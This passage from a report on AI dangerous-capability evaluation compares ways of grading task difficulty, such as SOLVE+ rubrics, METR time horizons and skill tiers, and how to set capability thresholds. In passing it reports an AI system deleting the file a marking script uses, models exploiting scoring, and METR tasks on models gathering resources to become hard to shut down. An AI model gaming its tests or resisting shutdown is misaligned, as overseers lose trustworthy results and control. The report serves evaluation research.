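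The rubric in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) ties its steps more closely to what a tester does. It scores how hard a flaw is to detect and how hard it is to exploit. A detection score of 2 means an automatic scanner finds the flaw, 3 means finding it takes a trivial manual search using information from the web, and 4 means it takes public security tools or a more demanding manual search. Two graders could settle a disagreement between 2 and 3 by running a scanner. But scanners improve, so the same flaw may score 3 today and 2 next year.

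SOLVE+ extends the method to whole attacks. It covers six capabilities: vulnerability research, exploit development, reconnaissance, operational security, social engineering (manipulating people), and planning and orchestration. The evaluator divides a scenario into steps and scores each one using tables that describe what each score means. For the breadth of reconnaissance, a 0 means the challenge supplies the target's details. A 5 can mean combining sources from inside and outside a network to find a known target, and a 10 means a hardened target that actively works against reconnaissance.

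The formula above combines the capabilities within each step, then combines the steps into a scenario score. Irregular scores planning once for the whole scenario and adds a fifth of that score, at most two points, to the total. Its worked example is a ten-step operation based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group widely linked to Russian intelligence. The two hardest steps score 3.4 and 3.0, so every step is easy by Irregular's bands. The planning score of 4.2 adds 0.84, bringing the total to 5.4, which is medium.

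Irregular calls the scenario score "coarse by design" and publishes it with a profile of the individual steps. In an earlier notice, it warned that the single score "may be misleading" because scenarios with similar totals can require very different skills. An evaluator who divides the same operation into more steps may also get a higher total, unless the smaller steps receive correspondingly lower scores. Under the formula, ten steps that each score 3.0 combine to 5.3 before planning is counted, and twenty such steps combine to 5.9.

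### Expert working time

METR grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this approach at METR by timing people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks. Hours are easier to interpret than a rubric score and can be compared across different kinds of task. METR uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time.

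*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR hires and times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and try to finish as quickly as possible. A task has to be a coherent piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not count as a single thousand-hour task.

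The contractors come to each task with little background. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and thinks its times probably overestimate how long experts would need in their usual jobs. Someone who already knows a company's code may finish in an hour what takes a contractor a day. For a dangerous-capability test, the right comparison depends on the threat model, because an outside attacker also lacks background knowledge while an insider has plenty.

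METR grades a task's difficulty by the geometric mean of the times of successful human attempts, leaving out the failures. Suppose four people try a task, two finish in 4 and 9 hours, and two give up after 12. The geometric mean of the successful times is 6 hours, although the other two people would have needed more than 12 hours or would never have finished. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28–47%.

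But a failed attempt may be due more to low pay than to the difficulty of the task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that METR plays down its data on how often people succeed because participants had little incentive to finish long tasks. Someone who gives up after 12 hours might have finished in 14. Counting every failure as a sign of difficulty would make long tasks look harder than they are, while ignoring failures would make them look easier. Better incentives would reduce both errors.

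The choice of people also matters. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. ErnestScribbler worries that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones and compress the top of the scale. He could not test this with the available data.

The longest tasks have the weakest data. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks. Of the 31 that were 8 hours or longer, only five had human timings, and the other 26 relied on estimates. In March, METR (2026) compared estimates and individual timings with its best guess at each task's true length. About 80% of single timings were within a factor of three, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. If an estimate puts a task at 16 hours, the true length could easily be anywhere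 from 4 to 64 hours.

Errors of this size don't cancel out at the top of the scale, because the tasks with the longest recorded times include some that are truly long and others that someone overestimated. METR therefore expects most of its longest tasks to be shorter than recorded. Timing several people reduces the error. By METR's figures, the geometric mean of three successful attempts would be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time, compared with nearly three for a single attempt. But three attempts at a task that takes several days would require weeks of expert work.

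*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest evaluations in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that are more open-ended than those in the original collection and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. One added task is to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then score for usefulness.

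Working time is harder to define for a task like producing an evaluation. Debugging ends when the program works, but a person could always spend another day improving an evaluation. The time therefore depends on the quality METR requires, and two people may reach very different quality in the same week. An evaluator could state a standard along with the time, such as the hours an experienced researcher needs to produce an evaluation that colleagues would use, but someone would still have to judge whether the work met the standard.

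### Skill tiers

Another approach is to grade a task by the kind of person who could do it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has graded its cyber tasks in tiers that run up to practitioner and expert. OpenAI has sorted competition challenges into high-school, university and professional levels. SOLVE's bands also refer to newcomers, experienced researchers and experts. The labels in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* represent the skill an attacker would need.

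Tiers fit the wording of responsible scaling policies better than points or hours do, because both refer to people. If a threshold concerns help for novices, a decision maker can see why it matters that a model completes a task no novice could do alone. A decision maker who knows only that the task takes an expert three hours can't tell whether a novice could ever do it.

A tier such as "expert" is a weak measure of difficulty because it leaves out time and specialism. One expert-level task may take an hour and another a month. An expert in web security may be close to a novice in cryptography, so the tier should name a field. Tiers named after competitions are even less precise, because strong students can solve some challenges from professional competitions, and many working professionals have never practised the kinds of puzzles used in high-school competitions.

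Evaluators usually assign tiers by judgement, so a tier is an untested estimate of who can complete a task. They could test it by giving the task to groups of novices, practitioners and experts, and placing it in the lowest tier where most people succeed within a fixed time. Irregular considers extensive comparisons with people of different backgrounds important for verifying SOLVE, but has not yet made them at scale.

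Grading a task by both expertise tier and hours is more useful than grading it by either alone. If a task is described as "two days' work for a web-security specialist", a decision maker can see who could do it and how much of that person's time the model would save. The hours matter more in a threat model where attackers have the skills but not the staff, and the tier matters more where they lack the skills.

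### Easier ways to pass

Any of these grades can be too high if a model finds an easier solution than the evaluator intended. Suppose the intended attack on a server scores 8 on SOLVE, but the designer left a default password in place, and logging in with it would score 2. A model that gets the flag may have shown only that it can solve a task that scores 2. A task is as difficult as its easiest route, and the difficulty of that route depends largely on its hardest step.

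This is why Gekker and colleagues ask designers to map every output that would count as a pass. If the map is complete and the intended route is the easiest one on it, the task's grade is a lower bound on the difficulty of what a passing model did. If the map is incomplete, the grade measures only how hard the task is for someone who takes the intended route.

Methods based on human results offer some protection against shortcuts. If a challenge has a simple shortcut, at least one of a thousand competing teams will probably find it, and the first solve time will be short. Labels and rubrics lack this check because the people who assign them normally grade the solution they expect. But human competitors and contractors may overlook a shortcut that a model takes, or avoid one they regard as cheating. In Gekker and colleagues' example, an AI system deleted the file that the marking script uses,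 which a timed contractor asked to fix a program would be unlikely to do.

A model can also pass a task easily by remembering the answer. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that had to extract a flag from a file. It wrote out a command and the command's output, including the correct flag, without running the command or opening the file. The answer was evidently in its training data, so the task did not measure its ability to extract information.

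Evaluators can look for shortcuts after a test as well as before it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag attempts in which a model may have exploited the scoring. Several people then review the flagged attempts and correct the scores. In its January revision, METR changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat.

METR also checked whether models did better on tasks that are public. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% time horizon by no more than 5–10%, but the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR found no sign of memorised answers in simple checks. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of optimisation problems, and METR suspects that it shows how much a few tasks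 can affect a model's time horizon. A large difference between public and private tasks is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model memorised the answers.

Reviewing attempts is more practical than listing every possible route in advance, and it works for large tasks. Although a review can correct the score for a particular attempt, it can't establish how hard the task is for the next model, which may find a different shortcut.

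### What is hard for people and what is hard for models

All five methods measure difficulty for people or rely on a person's sense of it. The same tasks may be easy or hard for models for different reasons. Irregular says it is unclear, even in theory, whether difficulty is similar for people and models, and that SOLVE+ measures difficulty for humans because difficulty for models is a less established concept.

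Tasks that take human experts similar amounts of time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR looked at how GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

OpenAI found a similar pattern in its own research work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates differed much more between kinds of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code to run finished models. Task length may explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it, because doubling the length lowered success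 by only 11 percentage points.

In cybersecurity, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) warns that a model which solves a task with a 40-minute first solve time may still fail others with shorter times. The paper uses a difficulty measure anyway, because test scores have to be turned into estimates of risk somehow. Gekker and colleagues point out that designers can deliberately widen the gap between how hard a task is for people and how hard it is for models. In a test that involves finding flaws in encryption code, variable names that refer to unrelated encryption standards may badly mislead a language model, while a person might only find them annoying.

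Models seem to have particular trouble with tasks that have no clear right answer. In METR's November update, its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics by checking the answers automatically, but automatic checking is much harder for questions of judgement. A scale based on hours would miss this difference if it covered only tasks that a program can mark.

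The published evidence may also overstate how well human time measures difficulty. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied its method to other sets of tasks, but excluded a set from the main analysis if human time was too weak a predictor. A set was excluded if, for more than half the models, the odds of failure rose by a factor of less than 1.28 with each doubling of task length. The rule is reasonable for calculating time horizons, which would otherwise mean little, but it leaves the areas where human time predicts difficulty worst out of the main results.

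An evaluator could instead grade tasks by how well models do on them. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of finding software bugs, sorts 77 challenges into five tiers according to the results of three reference models. All three crashed the target program in 33 of the challenges, which form the easiest tier. Its authors acknowledge that the scale is circular, because they use the same models' results both to set the difficulty and to score the models. A model with different strengths might find the hardest tier easy, and the grades don't measure what a person could do with a model's help.

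One way to order tasks that should hold for both people and models is to change only how much help they get. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) has three versions of its tasks. In the hardest version of a web attack, the AI system receives only the address of the target application. In the next it learns which pages have flaws, and in the easiest it also learns the type of each flaw. Extra correct information should rarely make a task harder for anyone. A model that succeeds only when told which pages have flaws probably struggles to find those pages. The order applies only within a task, because the hardest version of one attack may still be easier than the easiest version of another.

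Difficulty for humans remains the better scale for some questions. Irregular suggests reading a SOLVE+ score as an estimate of the uplift a model gives its user. If a model completes an expert-level step, its user no longer needs an expert for that step, however easy it was for the model. This reading assumes that the user can tell which step to hand over and can use the result, but it connects the score to a threshold, which a model-based scale can't do.

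How hard a task is for humans predicts a model's performance on tasks it hasn't attempted much less reliably than it predicts a person's. A person who fails at novice-level work will almost certainly fail at expert-level work in the same field. That inference is unsafe for a model, so evaluators should include expert-level tasks even when the model has failed some of the easy ones.

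## From success rates to a capability level, and how fine the scale should be

Testing a model on tasks graded by difficulty shows evaluators how often it succeeds at each level. To compare the model with a capability threshold, they have to reduce those success rates to a capability level, the highest difficulty at which the model still succeeds at a chosen rate. The result depends heavily on the rate they choose, and its usefulness depends on how finely the scale divides the tasks.

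### Reading a level from a success curve

Irregular describes a simple procedure in which evaluators plot the model's success rate at each difficulty and join the points into a curve. The curve usually has an easy zone where the model almost always succeeds, a middle zone where its success rate drops, and a hard zone where it almost always fails. The capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to a success rate that the evaluators chose before the test, for example 10%. Irregular accepts that a single number loses information, but points out that decision makers often need one.

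In an invented example, model A succeeds on 84% of its runs at level 4, 60% at level 5, 33% at level 6, 14% at level 7, 6% at level 8 and 1% at level 9. By linear interpolation, its success rate falls to 50% at level 5.4 and to 10% at level 7.5. On SOLVE's bands, the model is therefore medium with a 50% cut-off and hard with a 10% cut-off.

The right cut-off depends on how much a failure sets the attacker back. A low cut-off makes sense if someone can keep trying until an attempt works, like the insider who could make ten attempts unnoticed. A plan with many steps in a row needs much higher reliability.

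METR considered both cases in an example protocol from March 2024, which tests whether models could cause harm by acting on their own. Most of the protocol's tasks were routine ones that a model would have to chain together to gather resources and become hard to shut down, so a 10% success rate on each didn't worry METR much. It made an exception for tasks like building a biological weapon, where one success among many parallel attempts might be enough.

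METR advises against the seemingly safer rule of counting a model as capable if it succeeds even once, because the outcome varies too much. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of at least one success in ten runs and an 87% chance in a hundred. The result would depend on how many runs the evaluators made, and a developer who disliked it could repeat the test in the hope of a better one.

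Evaluators also need to fix the cut-off before they see any results. Otherwise, after Model A's test, a company that wanted to avoid new restrictions could reasonably argue for 50%, and a critic for 10%.

The procedure assumes that success falls steadily as tasks get harder. If Model A had succeeded on 12% of runs at level 9, its curve would cross 10% at 7.5, at 8.7, and again above 9. The highest crossing is the cautious choice, but the evaluators should first find out why the model did better at level 9 than at level 8. It may have remembered an answer or found a shortcut.

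METR's 2024 protocol avoids the problem of several crossings by adding up success rates. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, with task times at each level four times those at the level before. The sum of the success rates at each level is the model's capability level L, which converts to 4^L minutes. In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and on none above. The rates add up to 3.34, which converts to about 1.7 hours.

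Adding up the rates limits the influence of any one task, but it can hide a strange pattern. Another of METR's example models succeeds on only 70% of tasks that take several minutes, yet on 20% of tasks that take a month. Its score is 2.8 hours, but with a 10% cut-off it would be above the top of the scale. METR considers this pattern a warning sign and advises evaluators to assume that the score is misleading.

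### The time-horizon calculation

For its current time horizons, METR fits a smooth curve to all of a model's results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the model's predicted success rate on a task that takes a skilled person time t. The fit produces two numbers for each model. The first, h, is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. The second, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, since each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^β. Rearranging the formula gives the time horizon at any cut-off:

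t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the time horizon is simply h. At 80% it is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported GPT-5's original time horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8, so the formula gives a 10% time horizon of about 34 hours. The choice of cut-off therefore changes the time horizon for one model from less than half an hour to more than a day. The 34 hours is an extrapolation, because even METR's enlarged collection had no task longer than 30 hours.

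METR cautions that a two-hour time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR also warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do any intellectual work that takes a person two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) includes this limit in its definition of a time horizon at success rate q, which is the human time at which a model's average success equals q on tasks from a particular distribution. A time horizon for software tasks therefore doesn't directly measure skill in biology.

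In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% time horizon of any model METR had measured, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% time horizon was little more than an hour. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

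The shape of the fitted curve can make a model's 50% time horizon fall even when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the curve slope gently, which keeps predicted success high on long tasks. If a policy had set a threshold at 10 hours, a model could have dropped below it by becoming more reliable at easy tasks.

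When METR tried several other reasonable curves, the results for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 2 at 80%. Errors in the recorded task lengths probably also inflate the 50% figures of the strongest models. One correction method suggested a reduction of about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR's January revision of its task collection raised GPT-5's 50% time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes most of the difference to the new tasks and to chance. If a threshold had been set at 180 minutes, GPT-5 would have been below it before the revision and above it afterwards. Both confidence intervals for GPT-5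 include 180 minutes, so a careful evaluator would not have drawn a firm conclusion either time.

Equal proportional increases in task length may also not be equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

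This flat stretch matters little for a threshold at several hours or days, but it's a reason to check any scale before treating its steps as equal. On a rubric, the step from 6 to 7 may be larger or smaller than the step from 7 to 8.

### How certain the level is

Model A's capability level may be at or above a threshold at level 8, even though its estimated level is 7.5. If the model succeeded on 6 of 100 independent runs at level 8, the 95% interval for its true success rate there is about 3% to 12%, which includes the 10% cut-off.

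The runs are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose the 100 runs are ten attempts at each of ten tasks. All six successes could come from a single task that the model solves a little more than half the time, while it never solves the other nine. Repeating the ten tasks would show more precisely how often the model solves that one, but wouldn't show how it would do on other tasks at level 8.

Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of runs. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, 100 runs carry about as much information as 18 independent ones (100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). The 95% interval then widens to roughly 1% to 26%.

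A correlation of 0.5 is plausible, since GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on most tasks near its time horizon imply a correlation of around two-thirds. METR accounts for this correlation in its confidence intervals by resampling families of similar tasks, then tasks within them, then individual runs.

METR's usual six runs per task are enough to estimate an average across many tasks, but not to classify one hard task. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each run, it will fail all six about 53% of the time. More runs take time and money. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a full evaluation, partly because people have to review suspicious successes.

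Under the 2024 protocol, if the confidence interval includes the threshold, evaluators treat the model as above the threshold unless they rerun all the tasks until the whole interval is below it, with a correction for the extra chances to stop at a lucky result. METR suggests that a capability with high catastrophic potential may call for much more than 95% confidence.

A model's measured level also depends on the test set-up. When METR changed its testing software, it compared the old and new systems on the same tasks. With the new software, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. The confidence intervals overlapped widely, but METR found a statistically significant difference in GPT-4o's scores on individual tasks. It suspects that GPT-4o performed slightly better with the old software's prompts and tools. Getting a model's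 best performance is called elicitation, and a test with poor elicitation may give a level that is too low.

### Fine steps or broad bands

A second invented model shows what a coarse scale can hide. The table gives both models' success rates, with the band for each level.

| Level | Band | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Medium | 84% | 90% |
| 5 | Medium | 60% | 74% |
| 6 | Medium | 33% | 50% |
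| 7 | Hard | 14% | 30% |
| 8 | Hard | 6% | 14% |
| 9 | Expert | 1% | 4% |
| **Capability level at a 10% cut-off** | | **7.5 (hard)** | **8.4 (hard)** |

If the capability threshold is at level 8, Model B has passed it and Model A hasn't. Someone who sees only the bands would treat the two models alike.

The problem gets worse if the evaluators pool all the hard tasks into one success rate. With equal numbers of runs at levels 7 and 8, Model A succeeds on 10% of hard runs, exactly the cut-off. Its rate rises to 12% if three-quarters of the runs are at level 7 and falls to 8% if three-quarters are at level 8. A company could move the model to either side of the cut-off by changing the mix of tasks, without mislabelling any of them.

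Even with the finer scale, 100 runs per level are too few to separate the two models with confidence. Model B's 95% interval at level 8 is about 9% to 22%, which also includes the 10% cut-off. With 300 independent runs and the same success rates, the intervals would be about 4% to 9% for Model A and 11% to 18% for Model B, so the cut-off would lie outside both.

A concrete scale makes results from different tests easier to compare and gives earlier warning. Suppose the two models before Model A reached 5.9 and 6.7 at the 10% cut-off. Each new model has gained 0.8, so the next may reach 8.3 and pass the threshold. On the coarse scale, the four models would be rated medium, medium, hard and hard, which gives no warning that the fourth may pass the threshold.

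METR wanted a continuous and evenly spaced measure in its 2024 protocol partly so that developers could forecast a model's capabilities and set a safety buffer, a margin between the level that triggers action and the level they consider dangerous. Such forecasts rely on the steps being roughly equal, and Nguyen and Fithian's result shows that they may not be.

Concrete steps also leave less room for argument after the results are known. If the threshold is "hard tasks", the experts may have to decide during the assessment whether a particular task was hard enough to count, when they already know which answer would delay a release.

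The main argument for a coarse scale is that it takes less expert time. Irregular acknowledges that scoring a challenge with SOLVE takes an expert a long time if someone else wrote it. Timing people on the challenge is slower still. Choosing a label such as "hard" may take an expert a few minutes, and evaluators could use the time saved to write more tasks. Because the choice of tasks affects METR's results so much, adding tasks could improve the estimate more than finer grading would.

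Fine grades also give experts more to disagree about. Two experts who score a task at 7.6 and 8.3 agree that it is hard but disagree about whether it reaches level 8. Broad bands hide most disagreements of this size, though not those near a boundary. An evaluator could have several experts score each task separately and publish the spread, but that raises the cost further.

A reader may also take 8.4 to be accurate to a tenth of a point, although the success rates behind it have wide intervals and the task scores rest on judgement. If the experts scored every task half a point too high, Model B's true level would be 7.9, below the threshold. METR expects most of the uncertainty to be about whether the threshold is in the right place, and doesn't think that raising confidence in the measurement from 95% to 99% would add much overall.

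A precise threshold is also easier to game. A company that must stay below 8.0 can look for a defensible reason to rescore or drop a task, or it can put less effort into elicitation. METR's 2024 protocol warns that developers who revise their tests after crossing a threshold may face intense pressure to produce the result they want, and recommends scrutiny by independent experts. A coarse scale doesn't remove the incentive, as the mix of level 7 and level 8 tasks shows, but moving a model by a whole band takes a larger change.

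Concrete scales may also become outdated sooner. After its January revision, METR had to consider whether old and new figures were comparable. The 2024 protocol was meant to prevent this problem by giving every difficulty level the same total weight, so that new tasks would not be expected to change a model's score. METR's later experience with GPT-5 and GPT-4 suggests that this stability is hard to achieve. A label like "expert" can remain in use even when all the tasks change, partly because it is vague about what the tasks are.

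Broad categories may be the best scale available for open-ended work. When models design new AI evaluations, METR compares their work with a bar. According to Newsroom America, Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models are "borderline above the bar", whereas models were "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These labels show the direction of change, but it's hard to see what evidence would justify a numerical score such as 6.3.

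On balance, the case for fine grades is strongest near a threshold, where a small difference can change a decision. Far below it, they take as much work to assign but seldom affect what a company does.

### Designing a test around a threshold

Two bins are enough for a single yes-or-no decision if the boundary between them is exactly at the threshold. The experts then only have to decide whether each task is at least as hard as the threshold requires, rather than score it from 0 to 10. With a boundary at level 8 and a 10% cut-off, Model A's 6% at that level means no and Model B's 14% means yes, subject to the uncertainty in both rates. SOLVE's bands can't be used this way because level 8 is in the middle of one of them.

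The upper bin should consist mainly of tasks at the threshold, because much harder tasks would lower the success rate. If half the runs in this bin were at level 8 and half at level 9, Model B would succeed on only 9% of them and would appear below the threshold.

Two bins don't show how far a model is from the threshold. Model A's two predecessors might have succeeded on 1% and 3% of runs in the upper bin, and with 100 runs each, chance alone could explain the difference. At levels 6 and 7, success is more common, so improvement is easier to see. A company that wants warning before a model reaches the threshold therefore needs finer steps below it.

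The scale doesn't have to be equally fine throughout. For a threshold at level 8, an evaluator could grade tasks to the nearest half-point between 6 and 8.5 and use broad bands elsewhere. The evaluator could also concentrate runs at the threshold. With 600 runs, putting 300 at level 8 and dividing the rest among the other levels would measure performance at the threshold more precisely than an even split, but performance at lower levels less precisely.

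Evaluators can create some of the intermediate steps without writing new tasks. Gekker and colleagues note that limiting the time or number of attempts changes a task's difficulty but not its subject. Evaluators can also add checkpoints to a task. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a model that completes nine-tenths of an attack gets the same zero as one that never starts. Counting completed stages would distinguish the two and could show progress on tasks that no model has yet finished.

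Partial scores suit some threat models better than others. Gekker and colleagues describe two measures for Cybench, a set of competition challenges. One counts only complete solutions, which suits the threat of an AI model acting alone. The other averages success over parts of each task, which suits the threat of a person using a model for the parts they can't do. A model could reach a high level on the second measure and a low one on the first, so evaluators have to report which one they used.

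Tasks at the same difficulty should also vary in kind and overlap in what they test. A set of level 8 tasks that all involve the same type of software flaw could miss a model that is good at exploiting another. Hidden assumptions in a single task can make a capable model fail or let a weak one pass by luck, and overlap guards against this. Gekker and colleagues therefore want enough similar tasks for evaluators to be confident that luck doesn't explain the result. This brings back the trade-off with effort, since every extra task near the threshold needs careful grading.

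The test should also include easy tasks, because they can reveal a fault in the set-up. If a model fails every task at levels 8 and 9, it may lack the capability, or its tools may not be working. Under the 2024 protocol, evaluators should check that success approaches 100% as tasks get easier, and have someone read failed attempts. If a strong model fails at level 2, a technical problem is probably the cause, and its failures at level 8 are then poor evidence of safety.

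### When models outgrow the test

A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that evaluators need both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't to find its level. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and the confidence interval for its 50% time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Its results on shorter tasks supported the lower end, but METR had too few tasks that the model couldn't do to set an upper limit with any confidence.

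Saturation doesn't always prevent a decision. If a threshold is at level 6 and a model succeeds on 90% of runs at level 9, the company knows the model has passed the threshold, even though it doesn't know by how much. But if the hardest tasks are at level 7 and the threshold is at level 8, a 60% success rate at level 7 isn't enough to tell whether the model has passed the threshold, because the success rate might fall to 5% at level 8 or only to 50%.

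A low cut-off makes saturation come sooner. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was well within the range of METR's tasks, while the 10% horizon calculated from the same curve was beyond the longest of them. OpenAI's published success rates on its own research tasks show the same effect. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. With a 10% cut-off, the agents were already above the cut-off in both groups in March, so these two groups alone would show no change in level by October, even though success on the longer tasks more than doubled. With a 50% cut-off, the agents were still below it in both groups in October.

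Adding harder tasks reduces the uncertainty for a while. METR's January revision increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Three weeks later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose upper end was about 5.5 times its estimate.

Gekker and colleagues advise designers to estimate, before building a test, how long it will stay useful. METR's trend allows a rough estimate. In its January figures, the 50% time horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, if a new test's hardest tasks are four times as long as the best model's current time horizon, later models would reach them after two doublings, or a little under nine months. At METR's estimated rate for the period since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, they would take about six months. A team that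 needs several months to write long tasks and time people on them would have to start on the next set almost as soon as it finished the first.

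## Where on the difficulty scale a capability threshold belongs

A test built around level 8 is useful only if the danger begins near that level. Evaluators who put a threshold there should be able to explain what an attacker could do with a level 8 model but not a level 6 one, and why waiting until level 9 to act would be too late.

Gekker and colleagues want a capability threshold to be reasonably convenient to measure. It should also correspond strongly to the threat model, so that there is reason to expect harm to become more likely once a model passes it. Experts who look at the results should be able to agree on whether the model has passed. The threshold may be a test score, the number of software flaws the model finds from a given list, or a standard such as high-school level, as long as an expert can tell what that standard means for the skill in question.

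These properties tend to conflict. A score of 60% on a multiple-choice test is convenient and hard to dispute, but a model could reach it without making any attack more likely. "Enables a small group to build a weapon" matches the threat exactly, but nobody can safely test it, and experts would disagree about whether a model meets it. The threshold in the insider example does fairly well on all three, although its 10% success rate is only an assumption.

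### Several routes to the same harm

An attack usually takes more than one skill, and there is often more than one way to carry it out. Irregular therefore describes a threat model as a list of alternative combinations of capabilities, each with its own minimum requirements. An AI system poses the risk if it meets the requirements of any one combination. Irregular's example is a system that attacks large corporate networks by itself. A system that can only send deceptive emails to chosen targets is irrelevant to this threat, but the risk changes dramatically if it also has even basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving through a network.

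Suppose an attack has two routes. Route 1 needs skill X at level 7 and skill Y at level 5. Route 2 needs X at 4 and Y at 8. The table shows four invented models.

| Model | Skill X | Skill Y | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 7.5 | 4 | 5.75 | Completes neither route |
| D (C with Y raised by one) | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 | Completes route 1 |
| E | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | Completes route 2 |
| F | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7.0 | Completes neither route |

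Model F has the highest average score but can't complete the attack, while D and E can despite their lower averages. Each model's best skill score doesn't separate them either, because C and D both have a best score of 7.5 and only D can complete the attack. A company that set its threshold at an average of 6.5 would restrict F and release D and E.

Whether level 7 in skill X is dangerous depends on the model's level in skill Y and on the attacker. A person who already has skill Y at level 5 could probably complete route 1 with Model C's help, so the model is dangerous in that person's hands before it could do any harm alone. A useful report would give the model's score for each skill and its shortfall on each route. Model C is one level short of route 1 and four levels short of route 2, so evaluators should watch for improvement in skill Y.

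*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) separates a model's effect on scientific accuracy from its effect on operational tradecraft. In the chemical tests, the model gave no detectable scientific uplift, but one measure of operational uplift came close to the threshold, a result that a combined score would have hidden.

Minimum levels are themselves a simplification, since a model just below a requirement will sometimes succeed anyway. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses probabilities instead. It treats an attack as a series of necessary steps, so the chance of completing the attack is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the steps before:

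P(attack) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

If an attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of three steps and a 20% chance at a fourth, the overall chance of success is about 15%. A model that made one of the first three steps certain would raise it only to 16%, while one that raised the fourth step to 60% would raise it to 44%. The threshold therefore belongs on the skill that limits the attacker, at the level where that skill is no longer the bottleneck.

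When a step can be done with any of several techniques, the chance of success depends on whether the attacker can try them all. Two independent techniques with success chances of 30% and 20% give a 44% chance together (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06). If the first failure alerts the defenders, the attacker has to choose one technique, and the best chance is 30%.

### Comparing with what attackers can already do

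Such requirements show what an attack needs, but not how much of it a model would contribute. One way to place the threshold is to start from the skills and tools attackers already have. If criminals can easily buy tools that work at level 6, a model at level 5 adds little skill, and the threshold probably belongs above 6. The exception is a threat model in which cost or staffing limits attackers, because a free model at level 5 might let far more people attack at once.

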